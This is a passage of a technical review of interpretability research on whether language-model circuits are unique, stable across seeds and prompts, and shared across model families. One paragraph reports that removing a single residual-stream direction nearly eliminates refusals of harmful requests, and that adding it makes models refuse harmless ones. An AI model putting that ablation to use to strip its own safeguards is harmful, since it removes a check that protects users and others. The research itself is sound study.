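The GPT-2 results suggest that the last two views apply to different parts of one dictionary. About half of the latents recurred almost every time and could each serve as a node. About a tenth almost never recurred and are better candidates for grouping. The remaining 38% recurred in some runs but not others, so neither treatment clearly suits them.

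Li measured how much of an attribution graph survives when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed. Pairing latents one to one reproduced the graph with a score of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. Allowing each latent to correspond to a combination of latents from the other run raised the score to 0.57, so much of the disagreement came from requiring one-to-one matches. The score was 0.85 for the part of the graph between latents that the first dictionary had selected as active, but it fell to 0.47 when the second graph was also limited to its own selected latents, as in an ordinary attribution graph. Matching combinations of latents therefore recovers much of what two graphs have in common, but only if the researcher keeps latents that the dictionary would normally leave out.

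## Different circuits for one behaviour in the same model

Attention heads and MLP layers are fixed parts of a model, so retraining a dictionary cannot change a circuit made of them. But researchers running different searches have found very different circuits for the same task in the same model, and it is not obvious what the differences mean.

The earliest cases came from experiments that removed part of a model. In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers take over when an experimenter removes the name movers. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a broader version, the hydra effect, in which later layers partly compensate for the removal of an important attention head or layer. In both cases the replacement appears only after the removal, so the intact model could still have a single main circuit.

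More recent studies find different circuits without damaging the model first. There are at least three possible reasons, and they predict different results in further tests:

| Why two circuits differ | What further tests should show |
|---|---|
| Real redundancy: the model has two mechanisms, and either is enough | Removing one circuit leaves the behaviour intact |
| Mixed mechanisms: the model handles some prompts one way and some another | Each circuit fails on a recognisable kind of prompt |
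| Noise: the search picks different edges around the same working parts | Each circuit works on the other's prompts, and the edges they share do most of the work |

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They used a method called DiscoGP, which learns a number *l*e for every edge *e* in the model. The function σ turns this into a value between 0 and 1 that is roughly the probability of keeping the edge. Training rewards a circuit for solving the task with all other edges set to zero, for being small, and for leaving the rest of the network unable to solve the task. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with an extra penalty:

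overlap penalty = (1/|*E*|) Σ σ(*l*e), summed over the edges of circuits already found

where |*E*| is the number of edges in the model.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, one circuit had 1,158 edges and the other had 1,289, each less than 4% of the model. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap (intersection over union) of 4.1%. Without the penalty, two circuits from different seeds overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other test sets, covering grammatical agreement and code documentation, the penalised pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

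Chen and colleagues describe an overlap of 4.1% as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The circuits therefore share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, even though the search was designed to keep them apart.

The researchers conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in the normal model. If each were enough by itself, the model should still perform the task after one is removed. But when they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The remaining model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, and the second circuit scores 100% when it runs alone.

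One possible explanation is that both circuits depend on the 96 shared edges, so removing the first circuit also disables the second. Another is that the rest of the network counteracts them. Suppose each circuit adds 3 to the logit gap between the names and everything else subtracts 4. The full model has a gap of 2, and each circuit alone has a gap of 3, so all of them answer correctly. But removing either circuit from the full model leaves a gap of −1, so the model answers incorrectly. In this case the model needs both circuits, even if they share no edges. The search may favour such arrangements because it rewards circuits whose removal breaks the model.

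Running the second circuit without the 96 shared edges would help decide between these explanations. Other results in the same study suggest that the shared edges are the explanation.

### Eleven edges, then three

Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times on the IOI task. The circuits averaged about 930 edges and covered 7,382 different edges between them, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence that there is no common core. However, if the searches had picked edges at random, we would expect no edge to appear in all 20. The researchers also report that an 11-edge circuit, made by intersecting the circuits they had found, is over 90% accurate by itself.

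That looks very much like a common core. Overlap counts every edge equally, so 11 edges that account for most of the behaviour barely change the overlap score when they sit among 900 that have little effect. If so, most of the difference between the circuits is noise.

The researchers then tested every subset of the 11 edges and found three that reach 86.7% accuracy alone. They form a single path:

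```
input ──→ first MLP layer ──→ values of head 10.7 ──→ output
```

Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. This suggests how the three edges could solve the task. None of them carries information to the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend to all positions equally. In "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", Brian appears twice and Justin once. The head would therefore lower Brian's logit about twice as much as Justin's, leaving Justin's higher.

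In the intact model, the same head makes the right answer less likely. If this explanation is correct, setting all the other edges to zero turns a head that hinders the task into a circuit that solves it. Anyone can run that circuit, but it would not be how the intact GPT-2 small completes the sentence.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the model does not need any of the three edges. Removing all three from the circuits they had found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When they banned the three edges from a new search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the full task. The search succeeded when they gave it sentences with only one order of names at a time. But in those sentences the answer is always the first name mentioned, or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name repeats, and the result does not show that the model has another way to do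 the original task.

In a further test, they removed edges of the path from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. This is hard to explain, because removing one edge already breaks the path, so removing a second should lower accuracy only by breaking other paths that include it. The edge into head 10.7 belongs to few other paths, because the head is in the second-to-last layer. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on this result.

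### Finding a mechanism or making one

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the number of ways to choose 1,158 of them has more than 2,000 digits. The IOI test checks only which of two names scores higher. With this much freedom, a search could assemble a circuit that solves the task in a way the intact model never does. Earlier experiments make this a serious possibility. Drori pruned a sparse model into a circuit for a nonsense task, and Conmy and colleagues found that subnetwork probing could somewhat improve its score even on networks with reset weights.

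The most direct control for the overlap-penalised search would be to run it on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If it found accurate circuits there, its success on the trained model would mean little. If it failed, that would show the circuits depend on what the model has learned, but not that the model uses them in the same way.

A stricter goal can also make the circuits that a search finds more alike. Chen and colleagues ran another mask-learning method, Edge Pruning, with two different goals. When a circuit only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34.0%. The researchers consider the higher overlap misleading, because reproducing all the probabilities requires edges that have nothing to do with the task. But the narrow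 goal may allow many improvised solutions that the wider one rules out, and an explanation of a model should arguably also account for the probabilities it gives to wrong answers.

ACDC gave more consistent results. The researchers kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within a layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in every run. So about half of a typical circuit depended on the order, as we would expect if some edges can replace others.

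Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that different circuits must exist. They describe a circuit's effect as a list of *D* numbers, one for each output on each prompt, and round each number to the nearest multiple of δ. If no edge can change an output by more than *B*, the number of possible rounded lists for circuits of *s* edges is at most about

(2*sB*/δ + 1)^*D*

If there are more circuits than lists, at least two circuits must have the same list and therefore nearly the same effect. This doesn't show that they agree with the full model, which the proof assumes separately.

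The counting argument also gets weaker with more prompts, because *D* grows. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges, so there are at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if rounding left only two possible values for each number, 156 prompts would give as many possible lists as circuits, so each circuit could have a different list. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the claim that language models contain many faithful circuits, and that claim has to rest on the experiments.

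### All the subsets of twelve neurons

Some researchers look for alternative circuits within a group of neurons small enough that they can test every combination. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, and that removing 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines how many neurons in a group like this are necessary.

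The experimenter used three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, the experimenter selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the answer to the first step in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

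The experimenter tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of the twelve neurons. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, although a subset's combined effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the logit gap between the two answers by 0.5. If the gap is 2, any five neurons will reverse it, so two non-overlapping groups can each do so. If the gap is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. In this example, whether non-overlapping subsets exist depends on how close the model was to changing its answer,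 not on how many mechanisms it has.

The results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a gap below 4, and in 4 of the 13 cases with a larger gap. The experimenter chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are only exploratory. The comparison also mixes different questions and models, and it relies on logits because the experimenter did not check what the models wrote when they patched only one of the separate subsets.

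The same study gives reason for caution about the usual controls. On multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also affected answers to rephrased questions and to ten new questions. By the usual standards, the selected neurons look like a circuit for recalling capitals.

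But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that it carries information about any particular capital. A comparison with random neurons could not reveal this, because it tests the choice of neurons, and the problem was what had replaced their activations.

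The neurons for the two-step questions were more specific. On other questions, replacing their activations with ones from the question's own first step had little effect. However, activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the logit gap considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the original answer, whatever the replacement was.

### One task, several kinds of prompt

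A circuit search usually averages scores over many prompts and returns a single circuit. If the model handles some prompts differently from others, the average can combine the mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other used prompts that list which object is in which box, such as a key in one and a rose in another, and then ask what one of the boxes contains. They applied EAP-IG to Llama 3.1 8B, kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on each task:

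| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is as faithful as either specialised circuit, although the specialised circuits fail on each other's tasks. Of its edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

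Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an IOI sentence or replacing names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, which gave 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other circuit's variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

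The 86 pairs do not necessarily involve different mechanisms. In Llama 3.1, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two numbers did not work for three, which may only mean that the larger task needs extra parts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions, all from the IOI and box tasks, are better evidence of mixed mechanisms.

Some of the failures may still be noise. The researchers counted a failure only if the drop in faithfulness was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts, but this threshold does not account for variation between repeated searches. To measure that variation, they would have to compare circuits found from different samples of the same variant.

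Structural overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 45% for pairs that failed in both directions, 55% for those that worked in one direction and 54% for those that worked in both. Overlap was more informative within one set of variants, in which Qwen2.5-7B had to name the contents of one of several boxes. Overlap and transfer both declined with the distance between items in the list. The circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

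To address this, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits. Their method scores every edge for each prompt, then groups prompts whose important edges are similar. Without labels, it completely separated prompts from different tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method therefore works best when the mechanisms clearly differ, and its groups are better treated as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms than as a list of them.

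### The same task with rarer words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varies the prompts in a way that should not require a different mechanism. The task is to continue a repeated sequence: after "A B C D ... A B C", the model predicts D. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

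The circuits showed only weak signs of specialising by word frequency. Those for rare words were usually larger, but circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands, so most of the variation already appeared when the researchers repeated the search on new samples from one band.

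To test the edges that appeared in only one condition, they then added those specific to one band to the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by about 1 point. Edges that looked specialised for rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

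In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from different samples of the same band, but each circuit was about as accurate on the others' test data as on its own. These results fit noise around a shared mechanism much better than they fit mixed mechanisms.

The study also shows that edges found in most of the circuits capture a shared core better than edges found in all of them. Suppose a circuit needs one of two interchangeable routes, and each search picks one at random. The chance that five circuits all contain the same route is only 1 in 16, but one route must appear in at least three. Consistent with this, the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest, which was already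 poor at the task. An intersection of 20 circuits, like the one for IOI, is therefore likely to leave out much of what the circuits have in common.

A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models where direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, the same test detected the difference. In the Pythia models, it could have missed an advantage of less than one to three percentage points, and it did not look for specialisation inside a component.

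### Whole components or single neurons

How much circuits vary also depends on the units they are made of. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits of single MLP neurons, using six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the prompts.

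They measured consistency as the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by removing circuits, and subtracted the average accuracy lost when they removed another task's circuit from the loss when they removed the task's own. With EAP-IG, the results were:

| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
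| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

A circuit made of whole components is very similar from one prompt to the next, but removing it damages other tasks as much as the task it was found for. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Such an "addition circuit" may therefore consist largely of components that the model needs for any task.

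Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. Most of the neurons that mattered for one prompt did not recur in others, but removing the few that recurred damaged the task they were found on far more than other tasks, except in IOI, where removing the neuron circuit had no effect. The low consistency could mean that the model uses different neurons for different prompts, or that scores for single neurons are noisy. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents behaved much like neuron circuits, so switching to learned features did not solve the problem.

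Li and Subramani found the same contrast with RelP, but RelP and EAP-IG selected largely different components. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of method therefore made more difference than the choice of task, and a component circuit found for a task by only one method is weak evidence about how the model performs that task in particular.

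### Circuits with a guarantee

The circuits that EAP-IG finds also vary with the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, who treated circuit discovery as a statistical estimate and found that EAP-IG circuits changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased. EAP, an older method, also selected different edges when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI sentences.

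Anani and colleagues propose a way to keep only the parts of a circuit that are stable:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability *p*.
2. Run the same discovery method on each one.
3. Count how often the method selects each component or edge.
4. Include it if the share of runs that select it is above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share that reject it is above τ, and otherwise make no decision.

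A guarantee covers *r* changes to the original dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example, and

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

If someone changes *r* examples, the random deletions remove all of them with probability *p*ʳ, and the discovery method then receives the same data as before. The share of runs that select an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. With *p* and τ both at 0.9, *r* is 4, so the share can fall by at most about 34 percentage points, and an edge that started above 90% still has a majority.

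This is slightly weaker than the paper's theorem, in which the decision itself stays the same. Suppose the method selects an edge exactly when four particular examples are all absent. If someone adds all four, the edge appears only in the 66% of runs that delete all of them. That is a majority, but it is below the 90% threshold, so the procedure would no longer make a decision about the edge.

Guaranteeing stability against four changes also means that each run in this example uses only about a tenth of the data. Even with τ close to 1, the guarantee would cover only six changes. A larger *p* would cover more but leave even less data for each run.

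Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, using two versions of the IOI task and a number-comparison task. The stable circuits had up to 80% fewer edges and were at least as accurate. In image classifiers, the procedure improved accuracy on unusual images by up to 56%. For instance, the ordinary circuit for "African crocodile" included a neuron that responds to birds, while the stable circuit left that neuron out but kept one that responds to teeth. These results suggest that many of the edges and neurons in ordinary circuits are noise.

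A simpler version, which keeps the edges that appeared in most of the repeated searches, also raised accuracy on the copying task in Pythia by about five percentage points. But repetition cannot correct a systematic mistake. If EAP-IG misses an important edge on every sample, the procedure will exclude that edge with high confidence. If a dataset contains equal numbers of addition and box prompts, almost every sample will contain both, so the stable circuit could still combine two mechanisms.

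## Retrained models and models of other families

A circuit found in one trained model may be an accident of that training run. To check, researchers can train the same architecture again from new random weights, or look for the circuit in models of other sizes and designs. The new model may represent the same features, combine them by the same algorithm, or carry out each step in a corresponding component, such as a head in the same layer. A model can match in one of these ways without matching in the others. For example, networks trained on group composition used the same general method but learned different representations, a pattern called weak universality.

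In language models, most of the evidence for recurring features comes from models with fewer than 200 million parameters, with a few cases in larger ones. The evidence for recurring algorithms covers a handful of simple tasks in models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Components recur least, and even retraining one small model can change how many attention heads carry an answer.

### Attention heads after retraining

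Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 24 kinds of small transformer, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, from 50 seeds each, and two versions of GPT-2 small from five seeds each. They then compared the heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts. A head's attention pattern is the table of weights that shows how much each position attends to itself and to each earlier one.

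Let *A*i be the pattern of head *i* in one model, written out as a single long vector. Its similarity to head *j* in another model is

*s*(*i*, *j*) = average over prompts of cos(*A*i, *A*j)

and its stability is

stability of *i* = average over the other models of max *s*(*i*, *j*), where *j* runs over the heads in the same layer

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so taking the best match makes sense. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Other deep models had a similar dip in their middle layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, because the best match for most heads was at a similar depth.

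These scores have no correction for chance, and unrelated heads do not score zero. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. On a text of *n* tokens, the cosine between their patterns is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)/*n*)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. This may partly explain why stability fell as the researchers lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens, but two heads with fixed and different habits would show it too.

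Heads in the middle layers were also the least like other heads in their own layer. In early layers, where heads resemble one another, almost any head will have a close match in another model, so the high stability there may partly reflect redundancy.

How far heads recur also depends on the training method. Bali and colleagues retrained the models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Heads became clearly more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP layers, and the models predicted text about as well as before. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where heads attend, also tended to be less stable. Unchecked weight growth may therefore let separate training runs develop different heads.

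The researchers also set heads to zero one at a time. In deeper layers, less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions than more stable heads in the same layer. If this holds up, it would make circuits harder to transfer between models, but the correlations were small and noisy, and each came from the 8 to 16 heads of a single layer.

### Where a head looks and what it does

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information but not what it passes on. In the IOI circuit, the name movers and the negative name movers both attend to "Mary", so their patterns would match well on these sentences, even though they have opposite effects on that name's logit. The duplicate token heads and the induction heads supply the same information, but their patterns would match poorly because they attend to different words. A stable pattern is therefore weak evidence that a head's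 function is stable, and a changed pattern does not show that the function has changed.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, a type defined in advance. He measured this behaviour in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly.

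Their position varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott also reports that growth curves from models of the same size trained with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99. But any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate highly, so the shared starting time is better evidence. He too notes that attention patterns alone do not show what these heads contribute to the model's predictions.

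The residual stream seems to vary less across seeds than the heads do. Bali and colleagues compared the residual streams of models trained from different seeds using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, ignoring rotations. CKA scores were consistently higher than the stability scores of the heads. The two measures are on different scales, so the size of the difference means little, but different sets of heads could well be producing similar information.

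### The same features in rotated coordinates

If two models hold the same information in differently rotated residual streams, a single rotation should translate between them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tests this on a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters and on nine seeds of Pythia-70m. The small transformer reads sequences of three kinds of brackets and reports how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the sequence is still valid.

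Let *A*1 and *A*2 hold the activations of two models on the same text, with one row per token. The best rotation is the *R* that minimises

‖*A*2*R* − *A*1‖

McCann trained an SAE on one model and applied it to another. Without the rotation, the SAE's reconstruction was worse than the average activation in most internal layers. With the rotation, the SAE explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the small transformers and 85% to 99% in Pythia-70m.

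The rotations themselves look random. In *d* dimensions, the distance between a rotation and the identity, which leaves everything in place, satisfies

‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 tr(*R*)

where tr(*R*) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2*d*). That is 32.00 for Pythia-70m, which has 512 dimensions, and the measured average was 31.99. This agrees with the earlier result in *Features of SAEs are universal*.

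The coordinates rotate even during a single run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, the distance was 16.81, so the average cosine between an axis and its rotated version was about 0.72. A direction found early in training may therefore be out of date by the end.

Good reconstruction is limited evidence for shared features. In the small transformers, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so a rotation could succeed just by lining up the directions in which the activations vary most. A harder test is whether each latent is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. This supports the claim that a rotation accounts for part of the difference between seeds, which is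 weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of SAEs for different Pythia seeds matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. If one model's features were a randomly rotated copy of the other's, the best match among 4,096 directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann attributes the high match to only the encoder reading from rotated coordinates, but the decoder has to write in those same coordinates. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random values and many latents hardly moved during training, as may have happened with the public dictionaries for Gemma 2.

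The abstract also says that steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, transfer between seeds after the rotation. But the reported experiments applied the vectors only without the rotation, so this claim remains untested.

The small transformers also show that similar activations can come from different components. Four of them shared their input and output weights with the first model, and all five gave nearly the same answers, but their remaining weights did not closely match under any rotation and reordering. The effects of removing each of ten components from the first model correlated only moderately (0.52 to 0.69) with the effects of removing the matching components from the others.

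Models of different sizes have residual streams of different widths, so a pure rotation cannot connect them. In a 2025 study cited by McCann, Alan Chen and colleagues used more general linear maps to transfer SAEs between language models of different sizes. They saved substantial computation by starting a large model's SAE training from a small model's SAE. The saving shows that the models' features overlap usefully, although further training can change the initial latents. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs usually transfer from a base model to its chat version with little retraining. This is less surprising because the chat version starts from the base model's weights.

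### Neurons that recur

The hidden neurons of an MLP layer cannot rotate freely, so researchers can compare them across seeds without first fitting a map. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compares them across five GPT-2 small models that differ only in their seeds, using a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2024).

For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in another over 5 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly rotating the second model's layer:

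excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a rotated one

The second term shows how well the neuron would match if the axes were arbitrary. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. After 300,000 steps, the share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so the threshold does not mark a natural boundary. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

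Two models could have many features in common even if few of their neurons are universal, because they could spread the same feature over different groups of neurons.

Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions greatly, while removing all the others changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe as stated, because the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons. If the comparison used a smaller control group, the universal neurons could still be unusually important, but we would need to know how large that group was.

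### One task in sixteen training runs

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many heads carry the answer to the IOI task in the same five GPT-2 models, OpenAI's original GPT-2 small and ten training runs of Pythia-160m. They ran each model on one sentence but replaced the outputs of some heads at the last word with those from a sentence in which the other name repeats. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the answer to the second sentence. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose swap succeeds more than 90% of the time.

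| Models | Accuracy on the task | Heads in the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 98.9% to 99.8%, with the row below | 3 |
| Five retrained GPT-2 small models | as above | 2 in each |
| Ten runs of Pythia-160m | 91% to 99% | 1 in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, 5 in one |

(The five-head set is the smallest that the search found, while the other sizes are exact.)

In each of the five retrained GPT-2 models, exactly one pair of heads is enough. OpenAI's model was trained on different data and differs in a detail of its attention layers, so its third head may not be due to chance. The ten Pythia runs had the same data and architecture and differed only in the seed, which also set the order of the data.

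The 90% cut-off exaggerates some of these differences. If the best single head succeeds on 91% of pairs in one model and 89% in another, the smallest sets have different sizes even though the heads are almost equally good. But the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of pairs in one Pythia run and 23.6% in another, a difference too large for the cut-off to explain.

It also takes many prompts to establish that a set passes. If its true success rate is *q*, He and colleagues prove that a test with a 5% error rate needs on average at least ln(20)/*D* swaps, where

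*D* = *q* ln(*q*/0.9) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.1)

This comes to 42 swaps if *q* is 99%, about 1,260 if it is 92%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. In the GPT-2 models, estimates from only 100 prompts supported claims 38% of the time when those claims were false by half a percentage point. Studies that compare circuit sizes on small samples can therefore find false differences between models.

Components also change within a single training run. In the Pythia run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same steps, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set of heads the search found changed size twelve times, ranging from one head to five.

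These swaps show which heads carry the answer at the last word, but not how the heads obtained it. Three heads in one model might share a job that a single head does by the same method in another. Under Polger and Shapiro's corkscrew test, that difference alone would not count as a second realisation of the task.

### GPT-2, Pythia and larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find a small circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, as the models learned the IOI task or just before. Individual heads later lost this role and others took it over. The researchers concluded that the overall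 algorithm persisted and tended to be the same across sizes, although larger models used more components.

This is the best evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the components that implement it change. However, the researchers identified heads using scores designed for types already known from other models, so they would have been less likely to notice a new type.

The comparison with GPT-2 also showed that the same type of head can contribute to the task in opposite ways in different models. GPT-2 small's negative name movers, which work against the right answer, are copy suppression heads. Such heads lower the logit of a word that appeared earlier and that the model is already inclined to predict. Tigges and colleagues found that this type of head helps in Pythia, because both names are already likely and the head mostly lowers the repeated one. The pruned three-edge circuit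 in GPT-2 small may have worked in a similar way, but there the effect appeared only after pruning. The reversal between the two models fits their low equivalence scores.

Even within the GPT-2 family, the match may be less close than a circuit diagram suggests. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads they examined did not attend to the two names, which suggested that these heads behaved in more complex ways than the name movers in GPT-2 small. Later studies still concluded that the two models use the same circuit, which may be true if the circuit is described in less detail.

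Tracing the features that cause a head to attend to a word can make such comparisons more precise. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this for GPT-2 on a sentence whose answer is "Justin". Five MLP layers and one early head mark "Justin" as a proper noun, and a matching signal at "to" makes heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to the name. These are two of the three name movers in the original circuit. Finding the same features and connections in another model would be close to the evidence for universality that Olah and colleagues asked for in 2020.

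The number of heads needed does not consistently rise or fall with model size. He and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models on naming the capital of a country, which all three did with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed exactly three.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares Pythia and Qwen2.5 at three sizes each, which helps separate the effect of size from that of family. One condition of its factual task uses only facts that every model in a family can recall, so that larger models are not tested on harder facts. But the two families also differ in training data, and the factual prompts were plain completions for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5. A difference between the families on those prompts therefore need not come from the architecture.

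He et al. studied how instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. In the five models that refused most often, removing a single direction from the residual stream cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. They found the direction separately in each model, so the results show that a feature with the same role recurs, but not that the same circuit computes it.

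The closest comparison of algorithms at this scale is the two-step inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which researchers found in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Vision models

In the broadest comparison of features, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 image models. They gave each model the same 22,248 photographs, covering 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded which photographs it treated as similar. They then summarised these similarities in 50 dimensions per model. Each dimension assigns every photograph a non-negative number. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things.

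They matched the dimensions of every two models one to one and defined

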